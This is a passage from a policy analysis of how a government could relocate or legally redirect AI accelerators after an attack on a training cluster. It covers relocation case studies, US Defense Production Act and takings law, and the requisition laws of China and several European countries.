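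Breakage and idle time would probably cost more than the movers. If 2 percent of the hardware arrived broken beyond repair, replacing it could cost $660 million. By the earlier estimates, a million H100e in use bring in $0.7 billion to $3.5 billion a month, so two months out of use would cost $1.4 billion to $7 billion in lost revenue. A government in a hurry might accept that, but it would also lose two months of computing that it could have had by leaving the hardware where it was.

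### Two moves and their faults

In 2015, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), a US government center in California, moved its Edison supercomputer from Oakland to a new building in Berkeley. *Edison and Cori Status Update*, by Jacobsen, Butler and Declerck, reports that staff switched Edison off on November 30, finished the physical move on December 7 and returned the machine to users on January 4, 2016. Edison was down for five weeks, but the physical move took only one. Staff also upgraded part of the storage and changed the job scheduler, so the move alone might have been quicker. After the restart, power problems in the new building caused three outages in five weeks.

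NERSC had time to prepare for its move to Berkeley. insideHPC's *Time-lapse Video* (2016) dates the start of the relocation to the fall of 2015, and the Berkeley building was under construction long before that. When the center moved into Oakland fifteen years earlier, its machines were down for less than a week, but only after more than a year of planning and months of construction, according to NERSC (2000). A state that had just lost its largest cluster would have to do this planning while it waited for a replacement.

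Twitter removed servers from Sacramento in December 2022 with almost no planning. Elon Musk, who had recently bought the company, wanted to move about 5,200 racks to Portland, Oregon. Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally* quotes passages from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk in which a manager told him the move would take six to nine months, partly because the Portland rooms needed upgrades to handle different rack and power densities. Musk thought two weeks would be enough, one to move the machines and one to connect them. Asia Business Daily's *Moving?* reports that a hired crew then took out about 700 racks in three days.

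That is more than 230 racks a day, faster than the 175 a day implied by the estimate for 72-GPU racks. But the Twitter crew only had to get the racks out, and it did so without wiping the disks or using protective packaging. The building's operator had warned that some floors could bear only about 230 kilograms, apparently at any one point, and each wheel of a 72-GPU rack would put about 375 kilograms on the floor.

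The racks reached Portland safely, but the move caused software problems. According to Futurism's *Elon Musk Frantically Moved Twitter Servers Himself, Eventually Realized His Mistake*, Musk later admitted he had not known that Twitter's code contained 70,000 references to Sacramento, and Isaacson wrote that the service was unstable for two months. Data Center Dynamics' *Twitter closed its Sacramento data center on Christmas Eve* reports that a system for dealing with illegal and harmful content was among the things that broke. A company that gives up accelerators at short notice could have similar problems if its other services depend on them in undocumented ways.

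### Colossus 1 in an old factory

xAI's construction of Colossus 1 shows how quickly engineers can fill an empty building, although its chips were new. Epoch AI dates the start of work in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis to April 24, 2024. The site had 25,000 H100e by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2, when the hardware needed 139 megawatts. So it took 109 days to get the first quarter of the chips running, and only 22 more for the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* repeats a popular claim that xAI built the site in 19 days, but this is plausible only for the final stage.

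During those 22 days, xAI added about 3,400 chips a day, or 430 servers. At this Colossus 1 pace, the 125,000 servers would take about 290 days to install. Installing them in 63 days, as estimated for the reference case, would require almost 2,000 a day. That might be possible with crews working in four or five buildings at once, but it would be much faster than anything xAI did in Memphis.

The existing building helped a great deal but didn't solve the power problem. xAI first ran the site on portable generators and was still adding substations more than a year later. Epoch AI estimates that the site's usable computing capacity dropped from 276,000 H100e in July 2025 to 209,000 in September and recovered only in November. Satellite images from September showed that xAI had removed some of the chillers, and the third substation did not yet appear to be connected to the building. The accelerators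 behind the 67,000 H100e drop were presumably still in their racks, without power or cooling.

### Meta's emptied buildings and tents

Meta avoided the wait for power by using buildings that already had it. Some time after late 2023, it emptied five adjacent production data centers and installed a cluster of 129,000 H100s, "all in a matter of months", according to Meta (2025). At 10.2 kilowatts per server, such a cluster needs up to 164 megawatts, far more than any one of the buildings could supply.

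Meta had to do much more than swap racks. In *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*, Oladimeji (2025) reports that Meta engineering executive Yee Jiun Song told a conference the company had redesigned its loading docks, built robots to move the 450-kilogram racks and invented packaging that needed no crates. Meta also quadrupled the network in the buildings and dug trenches for fiber between them, while keeping its apps running from other sites. A government might copy the method, but few companies have five neighboring data centers and enough capacity elsewhere to empty them.

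Meta later put liquid-cooled chips into buildings of the same general type. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes 83,000 GB200s in five buildings of about 30 megawatts each. Meta split each group of 72 GPUs between two racks, mainly to double each chip's scale-out bandwidth compared with Nvidia's standard design. The buildings had no chilled water for the racks, so each of the two also needed a pair of extra racks to release the heat into the air. Each group therefore takes up six racks instead of one. With this layout, the reference case would need about 24 buildings and about 34,000 racks. That is slightly more than the 31,000 or so racks it would need with H100 servers, so the compact hardware would no longer have an advantage.

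The same engineers found that capping each chip's power let them fit more chips into a limited power supply. A GB200 can draw up to 1,200 watts, but Meta's cluster did the most total work with each chip capped at about 80 percent of that, because a chip loses proportionally less speed than power. A lab whose new site is short of power could do the same and run all its relocated chips a little slower. It would have to set the caps carefully, since the part of the building with the least spare power limits the speed of the whole training job. Ardestani and colleagues also say that operators have to plan for a new type of chip 6 to 12 months before it goes on sale, so a conversion that takes a few months may depend on much earlier work.

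Meta's tents in New Albany, Ohio, are the clearest evidence that power usually determines when a new site can start running. Meta can put up a tent for AI servers in about three months, compared with two to three years for a conventional building, according to Tom's Hardware. On-site gas plants are meant to power the tents. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* tracks their progress in satellite and drone images. Five tents looked structurally complete on May 18, 2026, but none was operating. By August 31, four were running, and about two-thirds of the neighboring gas plant's capacity was in use.

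Twelve more tents to the north looked finished by then, but none had power to run. Epoch AI projected that six would start by the end of November 2026. The other six depend on a power plant due in the third quarter of 2028, so they could stand idle for almost two years. Accelerators moved to those six tents now would be unusable until the plant was ready, unless Meta found temporary generators.

Sites built in a hurry can also be fragile. Meta had to cut power to an entire data center after an excavator damaged a single power pole, as its engineers recount in @Scale's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025). Taking that risk for speed is reasonable in peacetime, but after an attack such a weak point would give the enemy an easy second target.

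### When a move is worth the trouble

Even if an ideal building were ready, moving accelerators would take longer than reassigning them in place. If planning takes two weeks and testing at scale takes three, the reference case would be ready after about 67 days with 72-GPU racks and 98 days with H100 servers. Reassigning accelerators in place would take between 13 and 60 days. Some of the testing could overlap with installation, but a lab would still have no reason to move chips that can already train together where they are.

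Relocation makes more sense for chips that are nearly useless for large runs where they are. Suppose a government gathered 100,000 H100s from 1,250 company server rooms, each with ten servers. They would fill about 310 trucks, and at the labor rates used above, 500 workers would need 38 days to move and connect them. The resulting cluster would be a tenth the size of the reference case and about the size of the first stage of Colossus 1, with power needs similar to that stage's. Collecting the servers could take longer than the table's estimate, because the crews would have to visit 1,250 addresses and satisfy as many owners.

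Accelerators still in boxes are a better source. They have no users to remove and no coolant to drain, so crews could skip half the work. If a buyer's building is late, sending the chips to a powered site might bring them into use sooner than the buyer had planned.

A move may also be the only choice if an attack destroys a site's power supply but not its chips. Replacing large power transformers can take a long time, and the accelerators would sit idle until then. Their owner could move them in batches to several smaller sites, although a single training run across those sites would depend on the links between them. If the accelerators instead burned but the substation and cooling plant survived, the ruined cluster's campus might be the best place to install replacements, provided that its halls were usable and the owner was willing to risk another strike there.

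Elsewhere, empty buildings with power are rare because companies are already looking for them. The Information reports that Microsoft took over a site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where a utility had built one of the country's largest substations for a Foxconn factory that never came. The site now runs more than 350 megawatts of AI computing. A government that found a similar site could save many months, but it would probably be competing with an AI company that had found it first. Otherwise it would have to empty a building already in use, as Meta did.

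## United States law on taking or directing private computing capacity

The state needs the right to use an accelerator before engineers can reassign or move it, and the fourth premise of the argument for quick replacement is that the state can get that right within weeks. In the United States, whether it can do so depends mainly on who was using the chips. If a cloud company rents them out, federal officials could probably get priority use of them within days of an attack. If a company keeps them for its own products, the officials' powers are weaker and largely untested, and no statute in force clearly lets the president seize the chips. The most useful statute, the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it.

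### Four kinds of order

People use the phrase "using the DPA" on a company to mean any of four government actions. A priority order requires a supplier to fill the government's order before others. A compelled contract makes a company accept an order it would rather refuse. An allocation directs how a company divides a scarce material, service or facility among its users, whether or not the government is one of them. A requisition, or seizure, gives the government the property itself or the use of it, and is the only one of the four that takes the site out of the owner's control.

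| Act | Statute | Who can use it, and when | When it binds | Maximum penalty for refusal | Fit to installed accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | DPA, 50 U.S.C. 4511 | Agencies with delegated power, for a defense program | After 6 hours to 15 working days | $10,000 and one year in prison | Good for capacity that clouds rent out |
| Compelled contract | Same | Same, if the company is capable of the work | Same | Same | Good for standard services, doubtful for new ones |
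| Allocation | Same | Mainly the Commerce Department, if priority orders are not enough | On the date in the order | Same | Disputed |
| Requisition after a refused military order | Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | The president, for goods that only the armed forces will use | At once, after the refusal | $50,000 and three years in prison | Poor |
| Requisition of communications facilities | Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. 606 | The president, after proclaiming war or a threat of war | At once | $5,000 for a company, one year in prison for a person | Good for fiber links, doubtful for servers |

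### Priority orders and compelled contracts

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts they are capable of performing, and to perform them ahead of all others. Agencies use this priority power regularly, including for software and computing services, and Rozenshtein (2026) calls it the law's "workhorse" in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

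Presidents have delegated these powers to several departments by executive order. The Commerce Department has them for most industrial goods and services, which would include computing, and it lets the Defense Department and other agencies place orders under its rules. Energy powers are delegated separately, and a September 2026 order lets the Interior and Energy departments each use certain ones independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). A project that needed electricity as well as chips would therefore have to work with more than one department.

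Under Commerce's rules, each order is rated "DO" or "DX". A DO order takes priority over all unrated business, and a DX order, which the Pentagon reserves for its most urgent programs, takes priority over DO orders too. A supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. An order for emergency preparedness, which should include one responding to an attack on a data center, can set a much shorter deadline, as little as six hours if the disaster has already happened.

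The supplier charges its regular price and must put the same rating on its own orders to subcontractors. The government could therefore help a private lab that lost its cluster by having the Pentagon sign a rated contract with the lab for a trained model. The lab would then place rated orders with cloud companies for accelerators, and with manufacturers for optical modules and other parts.

The rules also let a supplier refuse some orders, unless Commerce directs otherwise. As Rozenshtein notes, a company can reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. It can also reject an order for a service it performs only for itself and has not sold in the past two years. This last exception could apply to Meta, whose four sites looked like the best group for a joint training run. If Meta had not been selling computing time at such sites, it could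 probably refuse a priority order for them. Commerce would then have to override the exception, and Meta could challenge that in court.

The criminal penalties are light, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that earns hundreds of millions of dollars a month from its chips, although its executives might take the prison term more seriously. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance. Section 707 of the act probably gives companies a better reason to comply. It protects them from paying damages when a DPA order makes them break another contract, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection would be especially valuable to a cloud company that had to evict a thousand tenants to comply.

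Title I of the Defense Production Act does not cover employment contracts. Officials can use it to direct a company to provide accelerators, but not to make a particular network engineer stay and connect them.

Compelled contracts are harder to defend when the company doesn't already sell what the government wants. Rozenshtein reports that James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, found that the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, believe they can force companies to supply products they don't ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to write that power into the law clearly, and it didn't.

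For accelerators, the government can avoid most of this dispute by ordering standard cloud service. It would have more trouble if it ordered a company to install a new training network or ship its servers to another state.

### Allocating chips that are already installed

An allocation lets officials take capacity from one customer and give it to another. Commerce's rules provide for three kinds. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. A directive requires a company to take or stop an action, and can make it divert supply from one customer to another. An allotment limits the amount that may go to a particular use. Commerce could, for example, order a cloud company to reserve 100,000 accelerators for the lab that lost its cluster, or limit the number that anyone may use for recommender systems. The company has no period in which to accept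 or reject the order.

Officials have little recent practice with this power. During the Korean War, the government used it to divide aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian factories. Rozenshtein reports that the allocation power has barely been used since the 1950s, except when the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic.

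One argument for applying the act to installed chips is its wording, which lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary or appropriate for national defense. The act's definition of facilities includes buildings and services related to their use. A data center is a building, and renting out its servers is a service. In the dispute over Anthropic's terms of service, Rozenshtein thought neither side was certain to win, but that the breadth of this language favored the government.

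Dodge (2024) argues in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* that the act covers AI chips. In 2003, Congress widened the act's definition of national defense to include protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, including "cyber-based" systems. Restoring a bombed data center fits that description well. But Dodge wanted the government to buy new GPUs from chipmakers ahead of other buyers. New chips have no existing users, so the proposal doesn't settle what officials may do with chips already in use.

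The best argument against a broad reading is the act's original structure. In 1950, Congress put requisition in a separate title, with its own conditions and payment rules. That title would have been unnecessary if officials could have used allocation to take machines from their owners. Courts have also become suspicious of large claims based on vague statutes, and under the "major questions" doctrine they expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of great economic importance. Rozenshtein points out that the Supreme Court recently used this doctrine against President Trump's emergency tariffs.

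Other critics object to how widely presidents have used the DPA. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that administrations of both parties have used it to subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Schadlow, in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, counts hundreds of uses, some only loosely related to defense. This criticism would be weaker after an enemy attack on the country's largest training cluster, because responding to such an attack is much closer to the act's original purpose than most recent uses are.

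How the two sides' arguments apply depends on whether a company rents out its servers. A cloud company sells computing by the hour or under longer contracts, so an official who redirects next month's hours is directing a service, as the act allows. Ordering a company to hand over servers it has never rented out is much closer to requisition, and physically removing them would be closer still.

Cloud capacity is the easiest for the government to reach legally, but AI labs are among the main tenants. A government that wants to spare AI research could do less harm by diverting the chips behind Meta's recommender systems and Google's internal products, though its legal claim to those is weaker.

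Title I also requires the president to make two findings before officials use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and the government must have no other way to meet its needs without serious disruption and hardship in that market. Dodge treats these findings as necessary for any use of Title I, but the statute's wording applies them to general market control, so an order for one cloud company's capacity might not need them. A careful president would make them anyway, since rising rental prices already show that accelerators are scarce.

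### What remains of the power to requisition

Title II of the original Defense Production Act (DPA) let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities that the country needed immediately and could not get by other means. Congress let it lapse in 1953 and formally repealed it in 2009. Only Titles I, III and VII remain (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII contains definitions and other general provisions.

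Section 18 of the Selective Service Act has no expiry date and still allows seizure. The president must first place an order for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. If the company refuses the order or fails to fill it, the president may take over its "plant, mine, or other facility" and run it. The company then gets fair compensation.

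Section 18 is hard to apply to a data center because Congress wrote it for factories that produce articles, and computing time is a service. Government lawyers might argue that a trained model is an article produced by the data center, but no court has accepted this. The articles must also be exclusively for the armed forces, which would rule out a model that the lab also planned to sell to the public. An older law for use in war or imminent war, formerly 10 U.S.C. 2538, is similarly hard to apply because it covers products and manufacturing plants.

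The Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to authorizing a seizure. Once the president has proclaimed a war or a threat of war involving the United States, federal departments may use or control any facility for wire communication, or remove its equipment, if they pay just compensation. The act's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services "incidental" to sending signals by wire or cable. A lawyer could try to argue that this covers a data center, since every server in it is on a network. But a training cluster mainly does arithmetic, and a court would probably conclude that the government was seizing 400,000 accelerators this way to get around the lapse of Title II of the Defense Production Act.

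The same power applies very well to optical fiber. If a lab wanted to connect several sites for one training run and another company owned suitable fiber between them, the president could make that fiber available to the lab.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block dealings in that property. If the United States has been attacked, the president can also confiscate property of the foreign persons, organizations or countries responsible. Officials could use IEEPA to stop a foreign tenant from using rented accelerators, which might free the chips for another user. IEEPA would not let officials take an American company's chips from an American user. US-owned chips abroad are a separate problem because another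 government controls the territory.

Federal agencies can also condemn land and buildings, permanently or for a limited period. Under the Declaration of Taking Act, if another law authorizes the acquisition, the government can obtain the property on the day it files the papers and deposits its estimate of the price with the court. This might be a fast way to get an empty building with a large power connection, the scarcest item in a relocation. However, the act covers only land and what is attached to it, and it is doubtful that servers on wheels count as attached.

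### The Defense Production Act's expiry date

The DPA's priority and allocation powers are in force in early December 2026 but are due to expire on December 11. They had been due to end on September 30 until a stopgap budget bill extended them (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and the president signed it at the start of September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

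Congress used to renew the act for longer periods, including five years in 2014 and six in 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The powers expired on September 30, 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress did not revive them until mid-November. If an enemy had attacked during those six weeks, the government would have lacked its main legal tool for redirecting accelerators.

If the powers lapse again, a few parts of the act will stay in effect, including the protection from damages and the provisions for voluntary agreements with industry. The Defense Department could still demand priority for military goods under section 18. Congress could pass an extension within days of an attack, but the lab would have to wait until it did.

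The proposed DPA Modernization Act would keep the powers in force until September 2031. Representative Warren Davidson introduced it in February 2026, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0. *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), from the bill tracker wtfvote.us, dates the vote to March 4 and the committee's report to April 15. Davidson also offered the text as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June. No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. The September stopgap changed only the existing act's expiration date.

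The bill would restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would also limit control of a material's general civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. Neither change would do much to slow redirection, because a president could declare an emergency on the day of an attack, and six months of control would be well within the one-year limit. The amendment would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, which is very little for a large cloud company.

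An expiry would also affect the government's ability to find suitable chips. Title VII includes a power to demand information from companies, which expires on the same date as the priority power. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to require reports on AI development. The order also asked owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power, which is most of what a national register would need. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

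### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, whose contract with the department barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A January memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to agree to that term.

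The legal answer depended on what the Pentagon wanted, as Rozenshtein explained the next day. If it had demanded the existing model without the contractual restrictions, the government would have argued that this was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic would have argued that a version without those restrictions was a product it did not sell to anyone. If the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model, that would have looked much more like a demand for a new product, and Anthropic might have had a free speech claim if training decisions count as editorial choices.

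A similar argument arose in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant the authority. Rozenshtein thought the government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which explicitly allows it to compel production, whereas the FBI had relied on a general procedural law. Even so, courts might hesitate to make a company build something it fundamentally opposed.

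Anthropic refused, and the deadline passed without a DPA order. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth moved to label it a supply chain risk, which would restrict use of its products in military work. Anthropic sued on March 9. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

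So no court decided whether Hegseth's threat was lawful. The episode shows that a large AI company may refuse even when officials threaten it with the act, and that officials may then try a different form of pressure. Excluding a company from government business would not help if the government needed that company's accelerators.

The government has a stronger legal position on accelerators than it had on Claude. An order for 100,000 GPUs at the usual price covers a cloud company's ordinary product and doesn't require anyone to change a model. The company would struggle to argue that supplying raw computing time expresses a view it rejects. Displaced customers would be more likely to object than the company, especially if the government gave their capacity to a competitor.

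### What the president cannot do alone

The president might try to seize the chips without a statute authorizing it. President Truman tried something similar during the Korean War, when he ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that the army needed the steel and that the Constitution gave him enough power to maintain the supply. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

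Title II of the DPA was still in force at the time, as was section 18 of the Selective Service Act. The government admitted it had not met the conditions of either law. It had called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis, but the Court was not persuaded that inconvenience gave the president a new power.

Lawyers still judge such cases by Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which says the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. When Congress has been silent, the president's power is uncertain and depends heavily on the circumstances. A priority order for rented computing is clearly authorized. An outright seizure of accelerators is close to the weakest case, because Congress once granted such a power, with conditions, and then let it expire.

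An attack on American soil would give a president a better argument than a labor dispute gave Truman. The Supreme Court accepted in *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851) that a military officer may take private property in the face of immediate danger, and that the government must then pay for it. But that rule covers only emergencies that leave no time for other action. Replacing a training cluster takes weeks at best, which is enough time for Congress to act.

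### Paying for six months of someone else's chips

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A priority order hardly raises the question of compensation, because the government pays the contract price. The question matters much more if officials take over a site or use an allocation so broad that a court treats it as a taking.

*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) is the most useful precedent for a temporary taking. The army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War and kept it for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the company a fair rent for the premises and payment for any loss in the value of its customer relationships. The government also had to pay for damage beyond ordinary wear.

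In 1943, the government took control of a coal mine to avert a strike, while the company's own managers continued to run it. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court found that this was a taking and upheld an award of $2,241.26 for the part of the operating loss that government control had caused. A government that took over a data center but left the owner's staff running it could therefore still owe compensation.

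Suppose the government takes a cloud provider's site with 250,000 H100e for six months, or 4,380 hours. Typical long-term rental prices in August 2025 started at about $1.30 per H100e-hour, and SpaceX's 2026 leases imply prices of up to about $4.80. The table also assumes that 30 percent of the site stands empty for three months after its return and that heavy use ruins 2 percent of the hardware.

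| Loss | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 250,000 H100e × 4,380 hours × $1.30–$4.80 | $1.4–$5.3 billion |
| Lost customers | 75,000 H100e × 2,190 hours × $1.30–$4.80 | $0.2–$0.8 billion |
| Extra wear | 2% of $8.25 billion | $0.17 billion |
| Total | | $1.8–$6.2 billion |

Rent is by far the largest part of the compensation. It already covers the chips' ordinary loss of value with age, so the owner can't claim that separately. The payment for lost customers is the least certain part. A small cloud company with a single site would be in much the same position as the laundry. Amazon or Microsoft could move many customers to other sites, which would reduce the claim. In a tight market, the owner might also find customers for the returned chips within days.

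Customers who rent computing capacity may get no compensation if the government requisitions it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a below-market price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output for the year. The Court held that the government had taken the steel and not the buyer's contract, so it owed the buyer no compensation. An AI startup that lost its reserved GPUs could be in the same position. A customer with exclusive rights to particular machines would have a stronger claim, because those rights are more like a lease.

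An order that only requires a company to stop an activity may not count as a taking. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners no compensation because it had not occupied or used the mines. Officials who ordered companies to stop running recommender systems could rely on that case, but they would have more difficulty if they then gave the idle chips to another company.

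The government does not have to pay before it takes the property. Owners can sue for compensation afterward, and the case may last for years without affecting control of the chips. But agencies need money to sign ordinary contracts, and the usual DPA fund is far too small for contracts on this scale. Dodge notes that the fund can carry over only $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriation. At $0.7 billion to $3.5 billion a month for 1 million H100e, $750 million would last between a week and a month.

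The Defense Department generally cannot use money from the stopgap budget for projects that had no funding in 2026. A large redirection would therefore probably need an emergency appropriation as well as a legal order.

### From order to control

Officials would probably need about three days to choose a cloud provider, write a contract and issue an emergency priority order. The provider might have only six hours to answer. An ordinary rated order would take two to three weeks longer. An allocation might take officials two to four weeks to prepare because few of them have written one.

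Congress could also pass a new requisition law. It authorized military force within a week of the September 11, 2001 attacks, but in a very short resolution. The Second War Powers Act, which widened the government's power to take property, became law 110 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

A company that wanted to resist would most likely obey under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, as Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to do. A judge can grant one within days, usually for up to 14 days, and can extend it for another 14. The table counts days from the attack until the operator has a legal duty to clear the chips. The right-hand column assumes that a judge immediately blocks the government's order for two to four weeks and that the government then wins.

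| Route | Without a lawsuit | With a temporary block |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency priority order | Day 3–4 | Day 17–32 |
| Ordinary priority order | Day 17–24 | Day 31–52 |
| Allocation | Day 14–28 | Day 28–56 |
| Seizure under a new law | Day 7–110 | Day 21–138 |

Most of the technical work comes after these dates, although engineers can inspect sites while lawyers draft the legal documents. A well-prepared lab might resume training around day 16 if there is an emergency priority order, nobody sues and the lab already knows the site.

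A lawsuit would not necessarily stop the handover. In *Youngstown*, a judge ruled against the government 22 days after Truman's order to seize the steel mills, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. The Supreme Court decided the case on day 55, and the government kept formal control of the mills for almost all of that time. A lab using chips under a similar dispute could start training while the courts considered the case. If the government lost as late as it did in 1952, a run that needed 100 more days would get about six weeks on those chips before the lab had to return them.

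## Other countries' requisition powers, and accelerators held abroad

The law is often less of an obstacle to redirection outside the United States. China, France and Britain all have emergency powers to requisition private equipment, so the fourth premise of the argument for quick replacement is probably true there for chips within their borders. But these countries have far fewer accelerators to take, and some of those accelerators belong to American companies that may be under orders from the US government at the same time.

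| Law | Trigger | Reach | Compensation | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: National Defense Mobilization Law, revised 2026 | Threat to sovereignty, security or "development interests" | Equipment and premises, plus services from listed industries | Damage and direct losses | Same day, if the threat is direct |
| United Kingdom: Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | War, terrorism or another emergency threatening serious damage | Any property | Optional under the act, but human rights law usually requires it | Same day, with a vote in Parliament soon after |
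| France: Defense Code, revised 2023 | Present or foreseeable threat to the nation's essential activities, or an urgent defense need | Any person, goods or services | Direct losses, but not lost profit | Day of the decree |
| EU: Chips Act, 2023 | The member states' governments declare a chip supply crisis | New chips from certain factories | Fair price | After their vote |
| EU: Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, 2024 | The same governments declare an emergency | Crisis goods other than semiconductors | Agreed price | After their vote, if the company accepts |

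### China's mobilization law

China's revised National Defense Mobilization Law took effect on October 1, 2026. Under the text in 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), mobilization normally requires a decision by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, and then an order from the president. If a direct threat needs an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act before the committee decides, reporting to it at the same time. The revision also added "development interests" to what the law protects. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) argues that this wording probably lets Beijing use the law short of war. That could matter after covert sabotage, when it might be unclear whether a war had begun.

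The April draft of China's revised National Defense Mobilization Law (NPC Observer, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)*, 2026) would let governments at county level and above requisition facilities, equipment and premises when official reserves can't meet the need in time. It exempts household necessities, the essentials of care institutions and anything that other laws protect. Accelerators are equipment, so Chinese officials would avoid the American dispute over whether an allocation can cover machines already in use. The draft would also let the government modify requisitioned property to meet military requirements, which could include adding a training network to an inference site. Afterward, officials would have to restore the property's original function, return it and pay fair compensation for damage and direct losses.

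The final law adds expropriation. According to 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026), expropriation transfers ownership to the state, while requisition is a temporary loan. The Institute for the Study of War wrote that expropriation had replaced requisition, but the title of the final chapter includes both. Requisition would be enough for a training run of a few months.

The draft also partly addresses how to keep the engineers, which the DPA leaves open. It requires telecom, cybersecurity and construction companies, among others, to perform "defense service", and it covers men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55, though specialists can be older. According to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), the final law keeps the list of industries. The list doesn't name cloud companies, but state telecom companies run many Chinese data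 centers.

A commercial lab could not use the requisition power itself. Under the draft, the armed forces, the police or the militia must request the property, so the army would have to adopt the lab's project. The cabinet and the Central Military Commission could instead use a separate power to control industries such as telecommunications and information networks. A company that objected could probably not delay either course in court. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* points out that China's judges are not meaningfully independent of the Communist Party.

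### China's computing network

Officials with the power to take chips still have to find them and make them useful. China has been working on this since 2022 through a program called East Data, West Computing, which steers new data centers toward eight regional hubs, several in western provinces with cheap power. The hubs contain ten data center clusters, and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei and Huawei's at Horinger each belong to one.

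The hubs and much of the fiber between them exist. In December 2025, a state research network that connects 40 cities with about 55,000 kilometers of fiber passed its official inspection. Liu Yunjie, the engineer who leads it, said it could combine distant computing centers at 98 percent of the efficiency of a single one. That is slightly better than Nvidia's result for two distant sites, but the figure comes without a number of chips, so it is weak evidence about very large training runs.

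The scheduling system is less complete. China Telecom and several public laboratories run platforms that send a customer's job to a center with free capacity, but they cover different groups of centers. The industry ministry's 2025 plan called for common standards by 2026 and nationwide interconnection of public computing by 2028. The country's new five-year plan, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (NPC Observer, 2026), has a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, but like the ministry's plan, it describes what the government intends to do.

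Even a finished scheduler would mostly assign separate jobs to centers with free capacity. It would not combine chips in ten cities into one training cluster. Chinese centers also use several makes of accelerator, which adds the software problems of mixed fleets. The network would therefore help China recover its total computing power and resume its experiments much sooner than its largest training run. It could also move users displaced by a requisition to other centers.

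State coordination probably helps most by giving officials a register of available resources. The mobilization law requires regular surveys of resources the state could use in war, and 佟 (2026), in *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, reports that the revision legally obliged surveyed organizations to supply the data. After a mobilization order, officials can also collect missing information directly. If the surveys count accelerators and describe their networks, the government could skip the week or so that engineers might otherwise spend looking for a site. The law also calls for common civilian and military technical standards, which Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, considers a precondition for converting civilian technology quickly to military use.

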